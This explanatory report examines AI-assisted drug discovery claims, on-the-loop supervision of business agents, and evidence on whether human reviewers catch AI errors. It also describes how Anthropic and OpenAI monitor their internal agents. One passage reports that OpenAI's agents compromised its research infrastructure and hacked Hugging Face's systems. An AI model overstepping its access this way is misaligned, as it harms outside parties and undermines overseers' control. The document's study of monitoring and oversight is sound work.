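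The FDA approved a competing drug, nerandomilast, in 2025, the first new treatment for the disease in more than ten years according to HCPLive (2025). Insilico's drug looked distinctive when the company chose its target in 2019, but it will enter a more crowded market if it succeeds.

### The claim of 12 to 18 months

In its announcement of rentosertib's phase 2a results, Insilico Medicine says that its 22 preclinical candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in traditional drug discovery. Chemists made and tested only about 60 to 200 molecules for each candidate. Petrov puts the average at about 13 months and says that the fastest candidate took nine months and the slowest, rentosertib, took 18.

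Estimates of how long traditional discovery takes vary between documents. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 4.5 years, while another Insilico page from 2026 gives "2.5 to 4-plus years". *TechBio 3.0* uses three to five years. Insilico's own time has stayed at 12 to 18 months, so its advantage looks much larger in the interim results than in the 2025 announcement.

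The timelines also have different starting points, with the 2025 announcement counting from the start of a project and the 2026 filing from the discovery of the target. Many drug projects begin with a protein that other researchers have already linked to the disease, which can save a lot of work. If the slower industry figure includes the search for a target and some of Insilico's projects started with a known one, the comparison overstates how much time the software saves.

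An average over nominated candidates also leaves out projects that never produced a candidate. Suppose a company starts ten projects, nominates candidates in six of them after 13 months each, and abandons the other four after 24 months each. It can truthfully report an average of 13 months, although it spent 174 project-months to get six candidates, or 29 per candidate. Insilico's published figures don't include the number of abandoned projects.

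The claimed 100% success rate in moving from candidate to the formal safety studies has a similar problem. Fierce Biotech reports that it excludes molecules the company dropped "for strategic reasons", a qualification missing from the company's 2025 announcement. A company might well call its reasons for dropping a weak molecule strategic. Passing this stage also means only that the safety studies can go ahead. By the end of 2024, regulators had cleared ten of the 22 molecules for human trials.

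Outsiders have checked only some of this. Journal reviewers examined the laboratory and trial results for rentosertib, but they would not normally verify a project's timeline. Petrov calls the benchmarks self-reported, and Fierce Biotech describes them as internal data. The company did publish the list of experiments a molecule must pass before nomination, including 28-day toxicity studies in two animal species, so it can't easily save time by nominating molecules it has barely tested. An independent check would need the start dates of all projects, including abandoned ones, and a comparison with other companies working on similar targets.

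### How much sooner a patient gets the drug

Ren and colleagues write that the path from target to clinical validation can take over a decade. If the total is ten years, the cycle-time formula from the first section can estimate how much time faster selection saves. Assuming it usually takes 3.25 years to reach a candidate, the middle of the range that Insilico first gave, this stage is 32.5% of the path. Cutting it to 13 months makes it three times as fast. The new duration is 0.675 + 0.325/3 = 0.78 of the old one, so the drug arrives about 22% sooner, after a little under eight years. This result depends heavily on the usual time used for comparison.

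| Usual time to a candidate | Time with AI | Time saved | Reduction in a ten-year path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 18 months | 1 year | 10% |
| 3.25 years | 13 months | 2.2 years | 22% |
| 4.5 years | 12 months | 3.5 years | 35% |

If the whole path takes longer than ten years, each percentage is smaller.

Rentosertib's history is less encouraging. If the drug is approved three to four years after phase 3 began, as Xu hopes, it will reach patients in 2029 or 2030, ten to eleven years after the software identified TNIK. That is no faster than the usual decade or so, and the 18 months of discovery would be about a seventh of it. Nearly two years passed between the last patient completing phase 2a in August 2024 and the start of phase 3 in July 2026, about as long as the software is supposed to have saved. One slow project doesn't disprove the general claim, particularly in a disease with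 many late failures. But a company that saves two years at the start can easily lose them while it analyses results, plans the next trial and raises money.

### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

Most recent accounts of success rates for AI-discovered drugs draw on a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that advises drug companies. According to ProMarket, the analysis covered about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached clinical trials. In phase 1, between 80% and 90% succeeded, compared with about half in the past. In phase 2, the success rate was about 40%, much the same as for other drugs.

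The samples are small. If 20 of 24 molecules pass phase 1, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. Pages published by IntuitionLabs, a company that sells software services to drug makers, put the historical rate at 40% to 65%. Even fewer molecules had completed phase 2, so the 40% success rate there doesn't rule out a real improvement or a real decline. The analysis is also two years old. AI-discovered molecules made up only about 1% of the drugs in clinical development at the time, according to IntuitionLabs, and the field has grown since.

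The pattern makes sense if AI has so far helped more with chemistry than with biology. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how long it stays in the blood and whether it harms the liver. A model can learn to predict these from records of thousands of earlier molecules. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps people with the disease, for which there is much less data. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* is more hopeful and points to the companies now investing in better target selection.

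Several projects have failed. The software company Schrödinger stopped work on its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports. iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, describes an eczema treatment that proved safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but missed its effectiveness targets. It also describes a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Patients on the higher dose seemed to improve at first, but the improvement did not last in longer follow-up, and the drug's developer ended the programme in 2025. The rentosertib result also rests on a short trial and the highest dose, so it may not last either.

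No regulator appears to have approved an AI-discovered drug yet. According to AJMC, Zhavoronkov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none had come through phase 3, and ProMarket reports that the first are only now reaching that stage. Insilico calls its phase 3 trial the world's first for a drug from generative AI. Such claims depend on how much of the work software must do for a drug to count as AI-discovered or AI-generated.

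### What regulators ask of AI-generated evidence

Regulators ask little about how a company found its molecule. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions explicitly excludes drug discovery. The agency judges rentosertib by the same kinds of laboratory, animal and patient data as any other drug, so Insilico does not have to prove that PandaOmics ranks targets well. The European Medicines Agency argues in a 2024 reflection paper that a poor model in discovery mainly hurts the company that uses it. If the model's results become part of the evidence for review, however, the company should follow the principles for other preclinical studies.

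The requirements are stricter where a model's output bears on safety, effectiveness or quality. In its draft, the FDA asks the company to define the question the model helps to answer and the model's role. The company then rates the risk by how far the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be, and tests the model in proportion to that risk. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model sorts trial participants into those who must stay in hospital after a dose and those who can go home. If the company bases that choice on the model alone, the risk is high, and the company needs strong evidence that the model works for these patients.

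This arrangement suits discovery because the later tests do not depend on the model that made the proposal. It does not protect a company that also uses AI to select the patients or analyse the results, since an error in either step can make a weak drug look good.

### Better choices or more of them

The success rates allow a rough estimate of how faster selection affects the trials. At the historical rates, 50 of every 100 molecules entering phase 1 go on to phase 2, where 20 succeed and 30 fail. With an 85% success rate in phase 1 and the same 40% in phase 2, 85 go on, 34 succeed and 51 fail. The industry gets 70% more drugs ready for phase 3, but also 70% more failures in phase 2, where the trials cost more and the participants are ill.

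On these figures, AI sends more candidates to phase 2 with the same average chance of success, so more will fail. If companies also start more projects because each one is faster, the number of failures will rise further. The extra attempts can still be worthwhile, for example when a disease has no good treatment. But the number of patients and the money available for trials then become the limit, and choosing badly wastes both.

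Insilico has a financial reason to produce many drug candidates. It earns most of its revenue by licensing molecules to other companies and working with them, and it receives some of that money long before anyone knows whether a drug works. Its partners have a reason to be careful, though. In March 2026, the drug maker Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, but only $115 million of that up front, according to IntuitionLabs. The rest presumably depends on later progress, so Insilico would not receive most of the money if its candidates failed.

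A company could also use some of the time it saves to test the target more thoroughly, for example in tissue from more patients or in a second animal model. If the software shortens the path to a candidate by 26 months and the company spends six of them on such tests, it still has a candidate 20 months earlier. The value of the extra tests depends on how many bad targets they would reveal, which nobody yet knows for most diseases.

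## What a supervisor on the loop does

A supervisor on the loop doesn't approve each action, so most of her work comes before the system starts and after it has acted. Suppose the pump manufacturer has an agent set the list prices of its 6,000 spare parts and puts the head of spare parts in charge of the agent. These prices are strategic as a group, because customers consider the cost of spares when they choose a pump. The supervisor has seven duties, and each requires information, authority and time that the company may not have given her.

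| Duty | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the mandate | What the company wants, and which systems the agent can reach | To forbid actions | Days, before the start |
| Set spending and risk limits | The largest loss the company can accept | To have the limits built into the company's software | Days, before the start |
| Choose escalation conditions | Past errors and what they cost | To make the agent wait for an answer | Days, then regular adjustment |
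| Watch results | A log of actions, running totals, early signs from customers | To read the records directly | Part of every hour the agent runs |
| Intervene | What the agent is doing now, and what depends on it | To stop it without asking anyone | Minutes |
| Reverse the action | How things stood before | To restore prices, cancel orders and pay refunds | Until the action becomes final |
| Revise the mandate | Interventions, near misses and complaints | To narrow permissions at once | Hours or days after each serious case |

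### From the mandate to its revision

If the mandate's only goal is higher profit on spare parts, the agent can raise prices for the owners of old pumps, who can't buy the parts elsewhere. Those owners may then choose another maker when they replace their pumps. The supervisor can guard against this by adding a condition that repeat orders must not fall by more than 2%. She also needs a technician to tell her what the agent can access. An agent with access to the customer database may be able to email customers, even if nobody considered this when writing the mandate.

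A limit on each action is not enough. Suppose the agent may also grant discounts of up to €500. At 20 discounts an hour, it can give away €10,000 an hour without breaking the rule. The supervisor therefore needs a limit on the total, which she can work out from the speed of her own response:

largest hourly exposure = loss the company can accept ÷ hours needed to notice and stop the agent.

If the company can accept a loss of €2,000 and the supervisor needs half an hour to intervene, the limit on discounts should be €4,000 an hour. The software that records discounts should enforce this limit, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions fails whenever the model misreads them.

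Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests four criteria for deciding when a bank's AI agent should escalate a case to a person in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*: the effect on the customer, the money at risk, how easily the bank can reverse the action, and how uncertain the case is. He thinks a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty may call for human judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not need it.

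Uncertainty is the hardest of these to turn into a rule, because a model can be confidently wrong, as GPT-5.4 was with some documents in the German due diligence tests. Conditions are safer when they are based on facts that other software can check, such as whether a new price differs from last month's by more than 5%. The supervisor also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a price change, the agent can keep the old price until someone does.

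The supervisor reads a sample of the cases that the agent did not escalate. She also follows the results, but early losses can mislead her, as they would have in the most successful NovaMind run. Comparing the cash with what the plan predicted for that date works better than a fixed loss limit. Some banks assign this supervision to a named person. In American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge*, Chabria, who works with banks on such systems, describes agents that each have a job scope, guardrails and a human manager, who supervises the agent directly and very frequently certifies that it is performing as expected.

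The supervisor can intervene by cancelling a single price change, narrowing the agent's permissions, or pausing or shutting down the agent. She needs the authority to do this alone. If she has to ask the sales director, and he is in a meeting for two hours, she will take more than two hours to respond, even if her screen shows her the problem immediately.

Reversing an action requires a record of how things stood before it. Restoring an old price is easy, but customers who overpaid will want refunds, and a customer who saw the wrong price and bought elsewhere may not return. The company should test the reversal before relying on it, because a tool for restoring 6,000 prices may contain errors too.

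The mandate then has to change as the system does. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, agents in live use often need adjusting every couple of days as models, company software and business requirements change. Pan reports that an executive at a large international bank found it hard to say whether a mandate could adjust from moment to moment, and thought the question needed more analysis.

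A sensible interim rule lets the supervisor narrow the agent's mandate at once but requires a superior's approval to widen it. Widening it safely takes more evidence than people tend to expect. If she has checked 100 of the agent's actions and found no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%, assuming she would have noticed every error.

### Acting before it is too late

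A supervisor can prevent lasting harm only if she is fast enough. If *N* is the time she needs to notice a problem, *D* the time to decide what to do, *A* the time to do it, and *T* the time until the action becomes irreversible, then

*N* + *D* + *A* < *T*.

Suppose the agent prices a €180 seal kit at €18. The company confirms each web order an hour after it arrives, and until then it can restore the price and cancel the order. The supervisor's screen flags the price 20 minutes after an order arrives. If she takes ten minutes to decide and the correction takes five, she finishes 25 minutes before the order would be confirmed.

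If nothing flags the price, she has to find it herself. In the worst case the error happens just after she has checked, so the longest safe interval between checks is 60 − 10 − 5 = 45 minutes. This limit also applies at lunchtime and at night. If nobody is on duty after six, the company can have the agent stop changing prices then, or delay confirming orders until the morning.

Suppose an agent signs a contract to buy the rival for €80 million. The signature binds the company at once, so *T* is practically zero, and a supervisor who notices a minute later is too late. The company may be able to pay the seller to release it, or resell the rival at a loss, but neither restores its earlier position. The only protection is for the board to approve the contract before anyone signs.

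The steps before the signature are harder to judge. In the first section's example, a negotiating agent could make offers of up to €80 million while the head of acquisitions watched. If the seller's acceptance would be binding, *T* depends on how quickly the seller replies, which the buyer does not control. Making every offer subject to the board's approval solves that problem, but once the agent has offered €78 million, the seller knows the buyer would consider paying that much, even if the buyer later withdraws the offer. A person should therefore approve each price before the agent sends it, though the agent can arrange meetings and chase missing documents by itself.

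A company can often lengthen *T* instead of hurrying the supervisor. For example, it can hold outgoing emails for 15 minutes or batch payments and release them in the evening. Unlike with prior approval, the action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so a holding period protects the company only if someone checks during the delay.

For many strategic decisions, noticing a mistake takes longer than reversing it. A company that moves its research budget from one product to another can move it back within a month, but it may take three years to learn that the move was a mistake. When results come this late, the supervisor can judge a decision in time only by examining the agent's reasons and assumptions when it makes the decision. If the decision matters enough for that, the company may as well require the supervisor's approval.

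Small actions can also add up to a change that is hard to reverse. The firm can undo one 2% price cut within an hour. After three months of such cuts, a competitor may have lowered its own prices, and may keep them low even if the pump maker raises its prices again. The mandate therefore needs to limit the total change, for example by requiring escalation when average prices have moved by 5% since the last review.

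### Which parts of a strategic process can run under supervision

The timing condition gives a rough division of the work that the earlier sections described.

| Work | When it becomes hard to undo | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the market, sorting documents, drafting option papers | When people rely on the result | On the loop, with separate checks for omissions |
| Changing prices within a narrow band | When the company confirms the order | On the loop |
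| Ordering laboratory tests of proposed molecules | When the laboratory starts work | On the loop, within a budget |
| Asking a seller about gaps in its documents | When the seller reads the question | On the loop for standard questions, approval for revealing ones |
| Offering a price for a company | When the seller reads the offer | Approval beforehand |
| Choosing the strategy and dividing the budget | Gradually, and before the results are known | Approval beforehand |
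| Signing an acquisition or giving a new drug to the first volunteer | At once | Approval beforehand |

On-the-loop supervision suits actions that are frequent and easy to undo, and whose errors show up quickly. It can cover most of the preparation for a strategic decision, but the commitments themselves need approval beforehand. These approvals take little of a company's time, since a purchase that takes months may need only four or five of them.

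The first row can mislead, because a draft is easy to correct only if someone knows it is wrong. If the system drops an option from the list or misses a clause in a contract, the supervisor may never notice, and *N* has no upper limit. The omission becomes final when the directors vote, so somebody has to look for what is missing before then, for example by reading the largest customers' contracts in full.

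### How many people supervision takes

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If the agents escalate 10% of these actions and each review takes two minutes, the 100 reviews an hour take 200 minutes, enough to occupy 3.3 people working without a pause. If each person spends 80% of their time on reviews and the rest on breaks, meetings and records, the company needs 4.2 people, or five in practice.

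| Actions escalated | Minutes per review | Review minutes each hour | People needed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 200 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 400 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 21 |

These numbers are averages, but escalations arrive unevenly. Five people at 80% provide about four reviewers at any moment. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes before a review starts. With five reviewers always at their desks, the wait falls to about 24 seconds. Any wait counts as part of the response time. Two minutes hardly matters for a price the company can correct within an hour, but it would use up most of the margin for an action that becomes final in three minutes.

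Supervision is hardest when many agents escalate for the same reason. If a supplier doubles its prices overnight, half of all actions might meet an escalation condition, creating 500 reviews an hour when four reviewers can together handle 120. The queue would grow by 380 cases an hour, so agents must wait safely when nobody answers. Someone also needs the authority to settle a group of cases with one decision.

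The number of agents one person can supervise depends on the same quantities. According to Banking Dive, McKinsey expects that one bank employee will probably supervise 20 to 30 agents. If each agent takes 20 actions an hour, 30 agents take 600. One person who reviews for 48 minutes of each hour, at two minutes a case, can handle 24 cases, so the agents can escalate no more than 4% of their actions. With 20 agents, the limit is 6%. If a bank plans on this ratio without knowing its escalation rate, its reviewers may fall behind or read less of each case to keep up.

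### What supervision costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives a rare breakdown of the cost of running an agent. For an agent doing a customer service task in banking, human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of variable costs and model use for 20% to 25%. McKinsey does not explain how it measured this, and it advises companies on such projects. The split excludes fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

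If the figures are roughly right, halving the time spent on reviews saves a company 35% to 37.5% of the variable cost, while halving the price of the model saves 10% to 12.5%. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review. This is good advice as long as the reviews it removes were not preventing expensive mistakes. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where reviews catch serious problems, where they change a proposed action and where they only add delay. He accepts that a bank may have to keep some checks for audit purposes even if they rarely change anything.

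McKinsey's fullest example is a bank that opens accounts for new customers. Five to seven agents do the work alongside ordinary software, and two to four teams of people supervise them. McKinsey expects specialists in risk and bank operations to review 10–20% of runs, and estimates that the cost per customer can fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. It calls the case illustrative, so the example is closer to a plan than a record of a bank's results.

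The example also suggests how long a review takes. In McKinsey's figures, an agent that handles 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000, or $2 for each extra customer. If oversight makes up 70% to 75% of that $2 and people review 10% to 20% of cases, each review costs about $7 to $15. At an assumed labour cost of $60 an hour, this pays for 7 to 15 minutes. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from separate examples, but it suggests that two minutes is optimistic when a specialist has to read the file. At ten minutes per review, the company with 50 agents needs 21 reviewers instead of five.

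### Anthropic's agents and their monitors

AI laboratories supervise more agents than most companies, and some now publish figures. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction.

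More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels and none was at AL5, so Claude was still working under close direction in roughly two thirds of it. The scale measures how much of the task the AI does, not whether a person must approve the result before it takes effect. If Claude writes an entire program from one prompt and an engineer has to review it before Anthropic uses it, Claude leads the task, but the engineer is in the loop. This seems to happen often. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code.

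Anthropic also published figures on its monitoring, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. This monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or roughly 21,000 in all. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. The 50 or so highest-priority cases each week go to a person.

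People could not supervise at this scale using the method in the staffing example. Reviewing 10% of a billion decisions a month, at two minutes each, would take 3.3 million hours, the working time of about 21,000 people. Fifty cases a week, even at an hour each, would take little more than one person's time. The researchers who gave the agents their tasks also supervise them, and the published figures do not include that work.

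Anthropic therefore relies on software to detect most problems and to stop some of them. This meets the timing condition for actions that the first monitor detects as harmful. If that monitor lets a harmful action through, the other system can find it only afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse. The low share of blocked actions may mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses a good deal, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

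All these figures come from Anthropic, which rated the work from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. According to Globaia, the independent evaluator METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. It found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. This finding is consistent with the absence of any work at AL5, but it does not verify the 26%.

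### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a similar division of work. The company says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still make the strategic decisions: they set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

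The agents still need a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier estimated the length of each task and judged its outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A task with one small correction counts the same as one that a researcher had to rescue five times, so the statistic shows that supervisors step in often, but not how much of their time this takes.

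OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, instead estimates how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. It varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but that 75% may include tasks that an agent completed after a person helped. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

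How closely a person should supervise an agent depends on the task. A researcher could reasonably check only occasionally on an agent that is monitoring a training run, but should follow the same agent closely while it writes code for running models. A company that sets one level of supervision for each agent, whatever the task, will probably watch some work too closely and other work too little.

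Researchers also have less attention to give each agent. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who only supervised for eight hours could therefore give about ten minutes to each hour of an agent's work. By mid-October, more than 10% of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once, which left less than four minutes an hour for each agent.

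OpenAI had to intervene on a much larger scale after discovering on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that provided the software environments for training. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI's models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The shutdown could prevent further break-ins but not undo earlier ones. OpenAI then restored the service with considerably tighter restrictions, and the computing power used for the affected kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

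A supervisor who restricts one agent should check where its work goes next, since another agent may take it over under a looser mandate. On 7 August OpenAI limited its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers had apparently moved much of their work to models without the new restrictions.

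## Whether supervisors catch the system's errors

Spending limits and time to respond help only if the supervisor can tell a bad decision from a good one. Suppose the pump manufacturer's pricing agent makes 1,000 price changes in a week and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks each change while the company can still reverse it. She catches 40% of the errors, which leaves 30. She also overturns 3% of the 950 correct changes because they look odd, which adds 28 or 29 errors. After paying for the review, the company has 58 or 59 wrong prices instead of 50.

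### When a review adds errors

A review reduces the number of errors only if the errors caught outnumber the correct decisions overturned. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The condition is then

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0285. To help overall, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct changes.

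Rearranging the condition gives *e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is 7% for this reviewer. If the agent got 10% of its prices wrong, her review would cut the errors in 1,000 prices from 100 to about 87. If a new model then halved the error rate to 5%, the same review would add more errors than it removed. A company that upgrades its system should therefore check again whether review reduces errors, even if the reviewer works exactly as before.

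The condition treats all errors as equally costly, which they rarely are. If a wrong price costs €100 on average and a needless reversal costs €10, the 20 catches save €2,000 and the reversals cost about €285, so the review is worthwhile. For an acquisition, blocking a good purchase may cost as much as approving a bad one. The formula also assumes that the reviewer replaces a wrong answer with the right one. If there are four options, she may reject the wrong one and choose another that is just as bad.

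### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias can be strong even when people have little reason to trust the system. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer instead of thinking for themselves. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot, which gave correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

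In a puzzle-solving experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got only about 31% of the puzzles right when the advice was wrong, and that access to the chatbot made them more confident even when the chatbot was wrong.

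Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. By the review formula, reviewers who behaved this way would help only if the system were wrong more than about 27% of the time. With the pricing agent, they would raise the number of errors from 50 to about 109. The comparison is rough, because the participants wanted help with puzzles and had not been asked to check the chatbot's work, and a lawyer with the contract in front of her should do better.

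More time and better pay probably won't solve the problem by themselves. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They also tested incentives, and found that faulty advice lowered accuracy under all of these conditions. People who trusted AI more followed the faulty advice more often, while those who enjoy hard thinking or are good at unfamiliar problems resisted it better. A company could consider these traits when choosing supervisors, though the correlations don't show that training would produce the same resistance.

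Attention also falls when errors are rare. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The reviewer in the previous section's staffing example handles 24 cases an hour. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, she will see an error about once every 42 hours, or roughly once a working week. As the agent becomes more reliable, she will wait longer between errors, and it will be easier to approve a wrong case along with the correct ones.

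Bainbridge also argued that people who only monitor a process lose practice at running it, although designers count on them to take over when something unusual happens. A head of spare parts who has not set prices herself in two years may no longer notice that €18 is too low for a seal kit.

Companies often have the system generate an explanation so that the supervisor can judge its reasons. But an LLM can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so an explanation can persuade her without helping her judge whether the answer is right. A useful explanation contains something she can check. She can check a claim that a customer can leave after a takeover if the system quotes the contract clause, but she has nothing to look up if the claim is that a rival is a good strategic fit because the two firms' strengths are complementary.

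### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply fairly directly to reviewers.

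On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone. A company will therefore usually find that AI helps its staff, but it may also find that its staff do not improve on the AI.

On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did 0.19 standard deviations better. The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Drafting a list of strategic options is closer to a creation task, while choosing between the factory and the rival is a decision task.

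Whether people or the AI did the task better mattered even more. When people were better, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Both patterns appeared in one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People who saw the AI's answer |
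|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 cases, people added four errors to the AI's 27 on the hotel reviews and removed 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. This hypothesis would explain why a reviewer who is bad at the task can't compensate by overruling the system only when she feels sure.

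Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. But results varied greatly between experiments, so some kinds of explanation may help with some tasks.

Almost all of these experiments used older systems than companies now deploy. If newer models outperform their reviewers more often, the average loss from adding a person may have grown. In the venture tournament, human-AI hybrids also failed to beat the best model, though the people there had no information that the AI lacked.

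### Managers who use AI for strategic tasks

Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Each watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter projects, listed their pros and cons, and picked the one more likely to succeed. One project, a water-filter bottle, had met its funding goal and reached the shops, while the other, a charging device, had failed. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and limited some to three minutes per project.

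| Share who picked the successful project | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per project | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Combining the rows gives 58% without the chatbot and 65% with it, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. The experiment therefore didn't show that the chatbot improves predictions, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Everyone judged the same two projects, so the result may depend on that pair.

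Without a time limit, people using the chatbot covered 9.4 categories of pros and cons on average, compared with 4.1 for people working alone, but made only 1.6 points in each instead of 2.4. They reported more information overload, felt less ownership of the analysis, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. People with both the chatbot and the time limit felt the most time pressure, and a supervisor with a queue of cases is in much the same position. An AI assistant may give her a longer list of considerations but leave her understanding each one less well.

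Camuffo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, had 976 managers plan a start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager first wrote a strategy alone, then revised it either alone, with GPT-4o, or with a simplified three-agent version of Aristotle, the system described earlier for building theories of a business. Two experts who did not know which group a text came from scored every version from 1 to 5.

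| Extra change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o | Three-agent Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' quality score (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Self-reported automation bias (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.18 |

The managers who used Aristotle became more optimistic, although the experts saw no improvement in their strategies on average. This is a problem for a company because a confident manager is less likely to ask for a second opinion. The effect was largest among the 113 participants with doctorates. With Aristotle, their estimates of success rose by 8.4 points more than those of people revising alone, but the quality of their strategies did not improve significantly. About 64% of them sent the system only one message, so most made little attempt to question its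 answer.

Among the 184 people with at least ten years of management experience, Aristotle did raise the quality score, by 0.42. Camuffo and colleagues describe this as an improvement "without confidence inflation", but these managers' confidence also rose, by 0.39 on the seven-point scale. The added confidence may be justified, since their work improved. GPT-4o raised the same group's quality score by 0.20, and with so few people the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that experienced supervisors need a specially designed assistant.

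The automation-bias figures come from a questionnaire, so unlike the puzzle experiments, they don't show how often anyone accepted a wrong answer. Managers who scored higher on the bias before using AI also improved their strategies slightly more, though this link is weak. Relying on a good system is sensible, so a company needs to know how reliance changes when the system is wrong.

### Rules that require a human

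Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as bail, welfare and child protection. The documents rarely cited evidence that people can do this, and he concludes that most research suggests they can't do it reliably. Such a rule then lets an agency use a flawed algorithm because a person is nominally checking it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

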